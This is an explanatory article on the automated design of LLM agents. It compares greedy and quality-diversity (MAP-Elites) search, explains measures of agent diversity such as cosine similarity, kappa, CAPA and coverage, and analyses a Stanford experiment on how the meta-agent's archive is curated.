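# Quality-diversity search and greedy optimisation in the automated design of LLM agents

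## How LLM agents are designed by automated search

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. An LLM agent is a program that calls such a model, possibly many times and with tools such as a code interpreter, to solve a task. A simple agent sends the question to the model once, asks it to reason step by step, and returns the answer. A more elaborate one might collect five answers, use further calls to criticise each of them, and take a vote. Even with the same model, changing the program around it can greatly change how many questions the agent answers correctly.

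At first, people wrote LLM agents by hand. Automated agent design uses a program to write candidate agents, test them, and use the results to write better ones. The program needs a rule for choosing which earlier agents to build on. Greedy search always builds on the highest-scoring agent so far. Quality-diversity search instead looks for a collection of agents that behave differently from one another, each scoring well among agents that behave similarly. It can build on any agent in the collection, including some with low overall scores.

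### Proposing, testing and storing

Most later work adapts the loop from *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024). In that paper's system, Meta Agent Search, a language-model program called the meta-agent writes other agents in Python. A framework of under 100 lines supplies basic functions, such as one for querying a model, and the meta-agent fills in a single function that receives a task and returns an answer. That function can contain any code, so the search can in principle find any agent a programmer could write. Most earlier methods changed only the wording of prompts inside a fixed program.

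In each round, the meta-agent reads the archive, the stored set of earlier agents and their scores. It describes an idea for a new agent, writes the code, and reviews its design twice to check that it is new and correct. The system then runs the agent on validation questions, a set reserved for guiding the search. If the code crashes, the meta-agent can try to repair it up to five times. The system then adds the agent and its score to the archive, even if the score is low. Hu and colleagues normally seeded the archive with well-known hand-written agents so that the meta-agent had something to read in the first round.

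The loop ran for 25 rounds on easy puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which the solver must infer a rule for transforming coloured grids, and for 30 rounds on each of four question-answering benchmarks. GPT-4 served as the meta-agent, and the agents it designed used the cheaper GPT-3.5. On held-out test questions in school mathematics, the best agent found scored 53.4%, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-written one. In reading comprehension, the scores were 79.4 and 65.8 on a scale that measures overlap with the correct answer. The gains on general-knowledge and graduate science questions were only 3.7 and 3.0 points, and the confidence intervals overlapped. A run cost about $300 on the question-answering benchmarks and about $500 on ARC, or roughly $10 to $20 per agent, mostly for testing.

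The ARC run also provides an example of stepping stones, designs that are not the best now but lead to better ones later. The winning agent wrote several candidate solutions and refined them using a complex mix of feedback. Hu and colleagues traced this mix to ideas that had appeared separately in rounds 5, 11 and 12: varied feedback, "experts" that each judge one trait such as simplicity, and simulated human comments. None of these scored highly when it first appeared, but they stayed in the archive and the meta-agent later combined them. This after-the-fact analysis of one search shows where the parts came from, but not whether a search without access to the weak early agents would have found something just as good.

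Another result loosely supports this. When Hu and colleagues started with an empty archive instead of ready-made templates, the mathematics score rose from 53.4% to 67.5%. They suspected that the search had explored more widely without the templates. But the empty start did slightly or clearly worse on the other three question-answering benchmarks, so the evidence is weak.

Meta Agent Search is not a quality-diversity algorithm. It prompts a language model for interestingly new agents, but it does not measure how differently two agents behave or reserve a place for unusual ones. Hu and colleagues suggest quality-diversity methods as one direction for future work.

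### What the next agent builds on

A parent is an earlier agent that the search modifies, or shows to the meta-agent, to produce a new one. Some systems choose one stored agent and edit it. Others show the meta-agent several stored agents at once, and the rule for choosing them is called context curation.

Suppose a search has written four agents, in this order:

- *Direct* asks the model once and scores 50%.
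- *Careful* does the same with longer instructions and scores 55%.
- *Voter* asks five times, takes the most common answer and scores 58%.
- *Coder* has the model write a program and submits whatever the program prints. Many of the programs crash, so it scores 40%.

The agents and their scores are invented, but the selection rules are in actual use and lead to different next steps.

| Selection rule | What the next agent builds on | With these four agents |
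|---|---|---|
| No selection (independent samples) | Nothing: the meta-agent starts afresh every time | None of them |
| Latest agent only | The most recent agent, good or bad | Coder |
| Best agent only (greedy search) | The highest scorer so far | Voter |
| Top-k selection | The k highest scorers | Voter and Careful, if k is 2 |
| Weighted sampling from the whole archive | Any earlier agent, with better ones more likely | Any of the four; Coder about one time in five if chances are proportional to scores |
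| Best per task | Any agent with the top score on at least one question | Coder survives if it alone solves some question |
| Best per behaviour cell | The best agent of each kind | Careful, Voter and Coder |

The last three rules can all keep Coder as a possible parent. Weighted sampling gives it a chance of being chosen simply because it is in the archive. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, chooses parents in roughly this way. Best-per-task selection keeps Coder only if it solves a task that the others fail. Best-per-cell selection keeps it because it is the only agent of its kind, and drops Direct because Careful is the same kind of agent and scores higher.

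### Why greedy search can stall

Greedy search has now kept Voter, which scores 58%. Suppose a fifth agent, *Debugger*, would score 70%. It writes a program as Coder does, but if the program crashes, it sends the error message back to the model for another try. Debugger is one small change away from Coder, but reaching it from Voter takes two changes at once, because the meta-agent must replace written answers with programs and also add the repair loop. If the meta-agent makes only the first change, it gets Coder again, which scores 40%, and greedy search discards it again. The search can keep trying small changes to Voter until the budget runs out. Voter is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it, although a much better agent exists.

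Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, attribute the problem to the assumption, made by most search methods of this sort, that changes to good solutions lead to better ones. This assumption fails when reaching the best solution requires passing through lower-scoring ones. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, scored simulated robots in mazes by their final straight-line distance from the goal. Some corridors end near the goal but behind a wall, so a robot that enters one scores well but has to lower its score before it can get out. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, had earlier dropped the goal from the search and rewarded only new behaviour. This beat a search that aimed at the goal in their maze and two-legged walking tasks.

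It is less clear that the lesson applies to LLM agents. The older algorithms made small random changes, whereas a language model trained on a lot of error-handling code might well turn Voter into Debugger in a single rewrite. A search that makes larger changes is less likely to get stuck at a local optimum. Pugh and colleagues also put the traps in their mazes deliberately, and how often such traps occur in the space of agent designs is an empirical question.

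Greedy search has another weakness, even when there is no valley to cross, because the score it acts on is an estimate. In *GRAFT*, Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues (2026) compared four automated methods on ARC, each returning the agent with the best validation score. The agent their own method chose scored 13.3 points lower on the test than in validation, the smallest drop of the four. Since the top agent's rank is partly due to luck, a search that builds only on that agent is choosing what to build on partly by chance.

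The drawback of exploring widely is that many tests go to the offspring of weaker parents. If a search draws parents evenly from an archive of twenty agents, the best one produces only one new agent in twenty. If small improvements to that agent were available all along, the other nineteen tests achieved very little. This drawback is easy to miss in the maze experiments because simulated robots are cheap to test. Pugh and colleagues allowed 250,000 tests per run in their small maze and a million in the larger ones. At $10 per agent, 250,000 tests would cost $2.5 million. Hu and colleagues tested 25 or 30 new agents per run, and Ebrahimi and colleagues, two years later, still allowed only 30 in most of their searches. With so few tests, exploring widely is much riskier than it was for the robots.

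### MAP-Elites, step by step

MAP-Elites is the standard quality-diversity algorithm and the source of the phrase "best per behaviour cell". Mouret and Clune describe it roughly as follows.

1. Choose a score to maximise and one or more features of behaviour. Cut each feature into ranges, so that the features together form a grid of cells.
2. Create some starting solutions, test them, and place each in the cell that matches its behaviour. Only the best in each cell stays; it is that cell's elite.
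3. Pick a filled cell at random, with every filled cell equally likely, and make a modified copy of its elite.
4. Test the copy to find its score and its cell.
5. If the cell is empty, or its elite scores lower, the copy moves in. Otherwise discard the copy.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out.

Most quality-diversity algorithms share this structure and differ only in how they make the modified copy, according to *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026). This makes the method easy to adapt to language models. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evolve mathematics problems for training. A language model rewrites the problems, and the cells are settings such as "scientific" or "environmental". *MadEvolve* (2026) describes MAP-Elites as a core component of current systems that use language models to evolve programs, such as AlphaEvolve.

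The two features for the invented agents are the average number of model calls per question (up to two, or more than two) and whether the agent runs code. These features form a two-by-two grid. The search starts from Direct.

| Step | Parent | New agent | Cell | Outcome | Sum of elites' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Direct, 50 | Few calls, no code | Fills empty cell | 50 |
| 1 | Direct | Careful, 55 | Few calls, no code | Replaces Direct | 55 |
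| 2 | Careful | Voter, 58 | Many calls, no code | Fills empty cell | 113 |
| 3 | Voter | Coder, 40 | Few calls, code | Fills empty cell | 153 |
| 4 | Coder | Debugger, 70 | Many calls, code | Fills empty cell | 223 |
| 5 | Voter | Picker, 56 | Many calls, no code | Discarded; Voter is better | 223 |

*Picker*, the new agent in the last step, asks five times like Voter but has the model choose among the answers.

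Greedy search would have taken the same first three steps. At step 4, it would have had to return to Voter, while MAP-Elites drew Coder, which had a one-in-three chance of being picked. Had MAP-Elites drawn Careful instead, the step might have produced nothing useful, which is a risk of searching more broadly.

The outcome also depends on the choice of grid. If the number of calls had been the only feature, Coder would have landed in the same cell as Careful, lost to it by 15 points and been discarded. Debugger would then have been as hard to reach as it was for greedy search. MAP-Elites is itself greedy within each cell. Hutchinson, Herrmann and Smith (2026), in *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, list the premature loss of stepping stones among the method's limitations, along with tests wasted on distinctions that do not matter. Pugh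 and colleagues tried to remedy the loss of stepping stones by giving each cell a second slot, which a copy that loses to the elite still has a 30% chance of taking.

The last column of the table is the QD-score, the usual measure of how well such a search has done. It is the sum of the scores of all the elites, with an empty cell counting as zero:

QD-score = Σ f(x_c), summed over all filled cells c,

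where x_c is the elite of cell c and f is its score. Hutchinson and colleagues first shift the scores so that none is negative, since otherwise filling a cell could lower the total. The QD-score rises when the search fills a new cell and when it improves an old one, and most papers report it beside the share of cells filled and the best single score. It is easy to misread. Four agents at 50% each give 200, while two agents at 90% with two cells empty give 180, yet anyone who wants one good agent would take the pair. Nor do totals from different grids compare, since a finer grid has more cells to add up.

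In at least one setting, searching for diverse solutions also produced the best single solution. Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that had to report whether a pattern appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel "retina". They ran MAP-Elites and a conventional evolutionary algorithm that selected for performance alone 20 times each, with the same number of tests. MAP-Elites filled more of the grid, and its best network also outperformed the conventional algorithm's best. When they traced the ancestry of four elites, they often found ancestors in distant parts of the grid. They described the draft as preliminary, and the retina task was already known to contain misleading paths, so it favours an algorithm that explores. The result shows that a diverse archive can help find a single best solution, but it doesn't establish that this is generally true.

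### Evolutionary search that does not reward difference

Not every evolutionary search is a quality-diversity search, though people sometimes confuse the two terms because MAP-Elites is both. An evolutionary search keeps a population, makes modified copies and lets some survive. If survival depends only on score, the search is doing top-k selection, which is close to greedy when k is small.

GRAFT, the system of Ebrahimi and colleagues, keeps a population of five agents. It chooses a parent by drawing three of the five at random and taking the best, then repeats this to choose a different second parent. A language model combines the two into a new agent, guided by samples of each parent's successful and failed runs. After every two new agents, GRAFT keeps the five highest scorers and discards the rest. The prompt asks for some novelty, but nothing protects an unusual agent with a low score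 from being discarded. If all five agents in the population already scored 50% or more, Coder would be discarded at the first selection.

GRAFT's near-greedy search averaged 82.0% across six test settings, against 67.1% for Meta Agent Search, which keeps an ever-growing archive. However, much of that gap was not due to selection. When Ebrahimi and colleagues withheld the samples of successful and failed runs, GRAFT's score on the mathematics benchmark fell from 91.6% to 56.7%, which they attribute to the samples having revealed answers in a format the scorer did not accept. On ARC the score fell only from 58.0% to 56.7%. GRAFT without the samples is the fairer match for Meta Agent Search, which scored 40.6% in mathematics and 55.8% on ARC. This reduces GRAFT's lead to 16.1 percentage points in mathematics and 0.9 on ARC. The comparison therefore does not support the idea that a large archive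 is necessary, but it cannot isolate the effect of the selection rule either, because the two systems also differ in their prompts and in how they combine parents.

Both Hu and colleagues and Ebrahimi and colleagues include a baseline named "Quality-Diversity" in their results. This baseline is a single hand-written agent that tries several different approaches to a question before settling on an answer, so its scores are not evidence about quality-diversity search.

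### Three separate questions

Arguments for diversity in agent design tend to mix claims that need different evidence. One claim is that keeping varied agents as parents helps the search find a better top agent for the same money. If this is true, it would justify keeping an archive during the search, even for someone who deploys only the best agent and deletes the rest.

Another issue is whether the agents that remain when the search stops behave differently from one another, since agents with quite different code may still fail on the same questions. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, found low behavioural diversity among the agents that a meta-agent had designed, which limits how far the agents can compensate for one another's failures.

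Even if the agents differ, deploying several of them together may not help. Voter and Debugger may well succeed on different questions, but a user who runs both pays for both and still needs a way to tell which answer to believe.

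## How diversity among agents is measured

Comparing the code of two agents requires no test runs, but it does not show whether they behave differently. Comparisons of behaviour usually start from the success vector, which lists an agent's score on each test question, 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

Several measures reduce two agents' success vectors to one number, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion. One common measure of similarity rises with accuracy even when the relationship between the agents' mistakes is unchanged, so a search that finds better agents can appear to have found less diverse ones.

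### Two pairs of agents on ten questions

Suppose four agents take the same ten-question test.

| Agent | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Q9 | Q10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose agents A and B each solve eight questions, six of which both solve, and agents C and D each solve four, two of which both solve. For any pair of agents, let N be the number of questions, R₁ and R₂ the numbers that the first and second agents solve, S the number that both solve, and F the number that both fail.

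Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With only 0s and 1s, it reduces to

cosine similarity = S / √(R₁ × R₂).

One measure of similarity between two agents is 1 if they solve exactly the same questions and 0 if they have no solved question in common. El and colleagues compared agents with this measure, and *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) uses one minus its value to reward novelty during a search.

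Hamming agreement is the share of questions on which the two agents have the same result, right or wrong:

Hamming agreement = (S + F) / N.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects this agreement for chance. If two agents have accuracies p and q and their successes are independent, they should agree on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the questions. Kappa compares the observed agreement with that figure:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

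A kappa of 0 means that the agents agree as often as independent agents would, and a negative kappa means that they agree less often. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used kappa to test whether image classifiers and people make mistakes on the same pictures, and called the result error consistency.

Coverage is the share of questions that at least one agent in a set answers correctly. For a pair, it is (N − F) / N, where N is the number of questions and F is the number that neither agent answers correctly. Coverage can also be computed for larger sets.

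| Measure | A and B | C and D | Pair that looks more alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.75 | 0.50 | A and B |
| Hamming agreement | 0.60 | 0.60 | Neither |
| Kappa | −0.25 | +0.17 | C and D |
| Coverage | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | C and D, loosely speaking |

Chance agreement is 0.68 for A and B, so their κ is (0.60 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25. For C and D, chance agreement is 0.52, so κ is (0.60 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.17.

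A and B are the more complementary pair, since each solves everything the other misses. But their cosine similarity is higher than the other pair's, and Hamming agreement is the same for both pairs because it counts a shared failure the same as a shared success.

A measure with "diversity" in its name may not measure diversity. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), an audit of measures for groups of language models, includes one called strict diversity, the share of questions that two models do not both solve. It is 0.4 for A and B and 0.8 for C and D. C and D score twice as high only because they both fail on four questions.

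### Why accurate agents look alike

The bias in cosine similarity follows from its formula. Suppose two agents succeed independently, with accuracies p and q. On a long test they solve about Np and Nq questions, and share about Npq. Their cosine similarity is therefore about

Npq / √(Np × Nq) = √(pq).

If both agents have the same accuracy, the expected similarity is simply that accuracy. The next table applies the formulas to independent pairs.

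| Accuracy of each agent | Cosine similarity | Hamming agreement | Kappa | Coverage of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0 | 36% |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0 | 64% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 75% |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0 | 91% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0 | 99% |

A search that raises typical accuracy from 50% to 70% would raise cosine similarity by about 0.2, even if the agents' successes stayed independent. An apparent trade-off between accuracy and diversity can therefore come from the measure. El and colleagues acknowledge this bias and report similar trends with Hamming agreement. But above 50% accuracy, Hamming agreement also rises with accuracy. Below 50%, it falls as accuracy rises, so improving weak agents can make them look more diverse.

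Part of the trade-off is real, because accurate agents have less room to differ. Two agents that each solve 80% of the questions must both solve at least 60% of them, so their cosine similarity cannot be below 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A and B are at that limit, so they are as different as two agents with their accuracy can be, but their cosine similarity is still higher than that of C and D.

A simple check is to compare the observed cosine similarity with √(pq), the value expected by chance. The observed similarity of A and B is 0.75, below the chance value of 0.8, while that of C and D is 0.5, above the chance value of 0.4. Kappa leads to the same conclusion.

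### What kappa does not correct

Kappa is better for comparing agents of different accuracy, but it too depends on accuracy. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that it cannot be high when two accuracies are far apart. Suppose one agent solves 90% of the questions and another solves 50%, all of them among the first agent's 90%. The second agent solves nothing the first misses, yet κ is only 0.2, the highest value possible for those two accuracies. A low κ between agents of unequal accuracy is therefore poor evidence that they complement each other. If exactly one agent is perfect, κ is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy, and if both are perfect, it is undefined.

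Klein and colleagues show that if one agent copied a fraction of its results from an equally accurate agent and drew the rest independently, κ would equal that fraction. C and D overlap about as much as if D had copied one in six of its results from C.

Estimates of kappa are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions. El and colleagues scored agents on 128 questions for most of their benchmarks. If the width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the interval for one pair of agents would be about 0.35 wide. Ten questions, though enough to illustrate the calculation, are far too few to establish anything about real agents.

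A harder problem is that some questions are more difficult than others. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, rewrites kappa as

κ = 2 × Cov / (1 − chance agreement),

where Cov is the covariance of success across questions, or S/N − pq for two agents. Anything that makes two agents succeed and fail together raises it, including questions that are easy or hard for everyone.

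Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and every agent has a 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 30% chance for a hard one. Two agents whose results are otherwise independent will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, so they agree on 70% overall. Both have 60% accuracy, so chance agreement is 52% and κ is 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375. Running the same agent twice would also give 0.375, since a language model's answers vary from run to run. Without a repeat run for comparison, it is hard to tell whether such a value comes from two somewhat similar agents or from two copies of the same one.

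Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much question difficulty affects the measured correlation between language models. They fitted a statistical model to the results of 72 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. It treats the chance of success as depending on both the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. Much of the correlation that earlier methods had found disappeared, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

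Language models can seem independent when question difficulty is estimated only from similar models, because a weakness they share looks like a difficult question. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty using only OpenAI's models, those models hardly seemed correlated with one another. The correlation emerged as they added models from other developers. The same could easily happen with agents from one search, since they usually all call the same language model. A fair estimate of difficulty would also need results from agents built on other models.

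A comparison of agents should control for question difficulty when the aim is to find out whether a search has made them more alike. Difficulty should stay in the comparison when the aim is to choose a backup agent, because two agents that fail on the same hard questions are poor backups for each other, whatever the reason they fail.

### When the wrong answers match

Success vectors do not record which wrong answer an agent gave, although that can affect the result of a vote. If three of five agents choose the same wrong option, that option wins the vote, but if they choose three different wrong options, the correct answer may win with two votes.

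Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a version of kappa that takes this into account. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. For multiple-choice questions,

CAPA = (O − E) / (1 − E),

O = the average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o), summed over the options o,

E = P₁P₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) × the average over questions of 1 / (m − 1).

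Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models assign to option o, P₁ and P₂ are the average probabilities they assign to the correct option, and m is the number of options. O is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each sampled an answer from its probabilities. E is what that chance would be if the models were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

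When agents return only a final answer, as they often do, the chosen option gets probability 1 and O becomes the share of questions on which the answers match. C and D both fail on four questions, and their kappa is 0.17 whether or not their wrong answers match. With four options per question, E is 0.16 + 0.36 / 3 = 0.28. If C and D give the same wrong answer on all four questions, O is 0.6 and CAPA is 0.44. If their wrong answers always differ, O is 0.2 and CAPA is −0.11.

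*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

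Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using measures meant to exclude the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. This is some evidence that accuracy and similarity rise together. But Jo and colleagues used both studies' methods as baselines and found that allowing for difficulty removed much of the correlation. Both studies also compare language models, whereas a search compares agents that may all use the same model.

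### Coverage and lucky guesses

Coverage has a practical meaning when a program can check the answers. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), one model tried to fix each software bug 250 times. Coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, and because code can be tested automatically, a user could in principle get most of that gain.

Without a reliable check, coverage can be close to meaningless. An agent that guesses on four-option questions has a 75% chance of missing each one. The chance that n independent guessers all miss it is 0.75ⁿ, so their expected coverage is

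1 − 0.75ⁿ.

If ten agents guess at random on four-option questions, at least one of them will get the right answer on 94% of the questions. With ninety agents, the number El and colleagues pooled for each coverage figure, the share that no agent gets right falls to about six in a trillion. These agents differ a great deal in which questions they get right, but their guesses are useless for answering the questions.

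Open-ended questions reduce the problem less than one might expect. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, used 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. A thousand attempts by the model Llama-3-70B covered 97% of them. Simply listing the thousand most common answers in the benchmark's training set, without reading the problems, covered 73%. Ten attempts by the model plus 990 answers from the list covered 91%. Yona and colleagues suggest measuring gains relative to the guesses:

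normalised coverage = (coverage − guessing coverage) / (1 − guessing coverage).

That gives 0.89 for Llama-3-70B. The value was negative for all the tested models from the older Pythia family, meaning the list of common answers did better.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, address the same problem by counting only the problems a model solves reliably. If a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ, its expected coverage after k tries is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. As k grows, this approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving. Their alternative, Cover@τ, is the share of problems for which pᵢ is at least τ. On one set of mathematics tasks, an untuned model solved 14.9% of the problems in at least a fifth of its tries, but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths.

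A similar rule for a set of agents would run each agent several times and count a question only if at least one agent solves it consistently. Larger sets need a stricter threshold. If an agent must be right in at least four of five runs, ninety random guessers would still cover 76% of four-option questions. If it must be right in all five, they would cover 8%. Running each agent five times also requires five times as much testing.

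Coverage also grows with the number of agents, so only sets of the same size are comparable. Since running one agent repeatedly increases its coverage, the fair baseline for thirty agents is thirty runs of one agent.

### Describing the program instead

Some searches sort agents by features of their design. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *HyEvo*, represent an agent as a graph whose nodes are either calls to a language model or pieces of ordinary code. A MAP-Elites grid then uses two structural descriptors:

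number of steps = total nodes,

share of model calls = model nodes / total nodes.

When the meta-agent writes a new agent, it receives a parent, a high-scoring agent and an agent from a different cell of the grid. The descriptors come directly from each agent's program, so they take almost no computation and contain no test noise.

Node count and model share can separate agents that behave alike. Voter, one of the invented agents from the earlier example, asks the model five times and counts the votes with code. If each call counts as a node, five of its six nodes are model calls, so its model share is 5/6. Picker replaces the vote count with a sixth model call, so its share is 1. A fine enough grid puts the two in separate cells, although both will usually return the answer given by most of the five calls. Direct and Careful have one model node each, so they always share a cell, even if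 Careful's longer instructions make it succeed on different questions.

Embeddings offer a less rigid description. An embedding model turns a text or program into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists e₁ and e₂,

embedding similarity = (e₁ · e₂) / (|e₁| |e₂|).

Text embeddings are also compared by cosine similarity, but their numbers describe the text instead of recording which answers were right, so the √(pq) bias does not apply. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compresses a 768-number embedding of generated code to two numbers, then adds the program's length, its complexity, and features such as whether it uses loops or recursion. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026), a system that recommends items with reasons, uses embeddings to find the three archive entries most similar to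 a new one. A language model then decides whether the new entry is really different.

Differences in design don't guarantee different behaviour. Agents that call the same model share its gaps in knowledge, so if the model doesn't know a fact, calling it five times and taking a vote is unlikely to supply it. Many changes to an agent's program also have no effect on its answers. *Relationship between Diversity and Perfomance of Multiple Classifiers for Decision Support* (2008) combined 21 conventional classifiers with deliberately different structures and found that their results were still highly correlated, at 0.88 to 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1.

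A fuller grid is not always better, because some cells may have no good solutions. *HMACE* (2026) used a language-model system to evolve rules for planning problems and plotted how the rules behaved. Good rules for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) fell in a fairly small region, while the archive for a scheduling problem kept filling new cells for several generations.

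### Choosing a measure for the job

Structural descriptors and embeddings are practical for guiding a search because they are available as soon as the meta-agent has written the code. Success vectors more directly capture differences in which questions agents can solve, but they need enough test questions to be stable. Whatever the measure, the search also has to reward accuracy, because an agent that guesses at random scores as novel by cosine distance and independent by kappa.

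The best way to choose a committee is usually to test the committee itself. If a program can check the answers, the useful measure is how many questions a new agent solves that the others don't. If the agents will vote, it is the accuracy of their vote on questions not used to choose them. When there are too many combinations to test, pairwise measures such as kappa can narrow down the candidates.

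The share of questions that both agents fail, F/N, is a good first measure of shared failures. Kappa can hide this risk. For example, two independent agents with 40% accuracy have a κ of 0 but fail together on 36% of the questions. CAPA or the rate of matching wrong answers can also show whether the agents fail with the same answer, which would look like agreement to someone who did not know the correct one.

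## Which earlier designs the meta-agent sees: the Stanford experiment

Meta Agent Search, built by Hu and colleagues, shows the meta-agent every agent it has designed so far. El and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether this growing record helps. They ran the same search under three rules for choosing which earlier agents the meta-agent sees, and concluded that showing only the best ones improves performance but makes the new agents more alike.

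Their results support part of that conclusion. Showing the meta-agent its best earlier designs worked better than showing it all of them, although on unseen questions the gain came almost entirely from mathematics. Showing the best designs did no better than showing none. The loss of diversity is plausible but small, and the measures make it hard to separate from differences in accuracy.

### Three rules in the same loop

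Each search ran the loop of Hu and colleagues for 30 rounds, starting from an archive of seven hand-written agents. The seven included one that reasons step by step, one that takes a majority vote, one that criticises and then revises its answer, and one that stages a debate between several copies of the model. Agents' scores on a set of training questions guided the search.

If A is the archive and φ is the curation rule, the meta-agent reads φ(A) before it writes the next agent. El and colleagues changed only φ:

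- **Cumulative curation** shows the whole archive, as Hu and colleagues did. The selection grows from 7 agents in the first round to 36 in the last.
- **Parallel curation** shows the seven hand-written agents every time. The meta-agent never sees its own designs, so the 30 new agents are independent samples.
- **Evolutionary curation** shows the seven agents with the highest training scores so far, which is top-k selection with k = 7.

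The comparison between parallel and evolutionary curation is the easier one to interpret, because both show the meta-agent seven agents in every round. Under cumulative curation, the meta-agent reads both more agents and worse ones than under evolutionary curation, so either difference could explain a poor result. A fourth rule that showed seven earlier agents at random would have helped to separate these two effects.

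GPT-4o designed the agents, and the agents called GPT-3.5. El and colleagues used four benchmarks from the original work: MGSM (school mathematics in several languages), DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). For the first three, they used 128 training questions and 200 test questions. For GPQA, they used 160 test questions and had only 32 training questions, so they asked each training question five times to reduce noise. They ran each rule three times on each benchmark, for a total of 36 searches and 1,080 new agents.

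### Scores on unseen questions

After each search, El and colleagues took the agent with the highest training score and ran it on the test questions. The table gives the average of the three runs, with the spread between runs in brackets. The hand-written column gives the result for whichever of the seven starting agents had the highest training score.

| Test questions | Hand-written | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
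|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 38.4 (2.8) | 41.2 (4.8) | 51.8 (7.6) | 53.5 (2.0) |
| Reading (DROP) | 64.8 (1.3) | 71.9 (3.2) | 72.6 (7.8) | 73.2 (5.1) |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8 (2.3) | 66.2 (4.2) | 67.8 (0.8) | 65.8 (3.3) |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 30.0 (2.4) | 29.7 (2.7) | 31.3 (0.0) | 28.5 (3.1) |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Evolutionary curation scored 3.0 points higher than cumulative curation on average. It was 12.3 points ahead in mathematics and 1.3 ahead in reading, but 0.4 behind in general knowledge and 1.2 behind in graduate science. Without mathematics, the two are nearly equal, with cumulative curation averaging 55.9 over the other three benchmarks and evolutionary curation 55.8. Parallel curation beat cumulative curation on all four benchmarks, but by at most 1.6 points outside mathematics.

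Parallel curation also finished 0.7 points ahead of evolutionary curation, but this difference is not evidence that it is better. If the spreads are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, and each rule scored higher on two benchmarks. Still, the results on unseen questions show no benefit from letting the meta-agent read its best earlier designs.

The claim that evolutionary curation performs best comes from the training questions:

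| Average over the four benchmarks | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent, training questions | 55.0 | 60.0 | 60.3 |
| Five best agents, training questions | 50.0 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| Fifteen best agents, training questions | 44.0 | 51.2 | 53.1 |
| Best agent, test questions | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Evolutionary curation leads parallel curation by 1.9 points among the fifteen best agents but by only 0.3 for the single best. It seems to improve the typical agent more than the top one, which is of little benefit to a user who deploys only the top agent. It also uses the training scores twice, first to choose parents and then to choose the winner. Picking the best of many scores inflates the result under any method, but using the scores twice gives evolutionary curation more opportunity to fit quirks of the training questions.

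Hu and colleagues reported 53.4% in mathematics with cumulative curation, while El and colleagues got 41.2% with the same rule, although both used GPT-3.5 for the agents and the hand-written agents scored almost the same in both studies. The evolutionary result of 53.5% is about equal to the cumulative rule's score in the original work, so some of the gap between the rules may come from differences in implementation or from luck. El and colleagues list several sources of randomness, including the meta-agent's sampling and the way an early score can change the course of the rest of a search. They limited each setting to three runs because of the cost.

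### Why the full archive may have hurt

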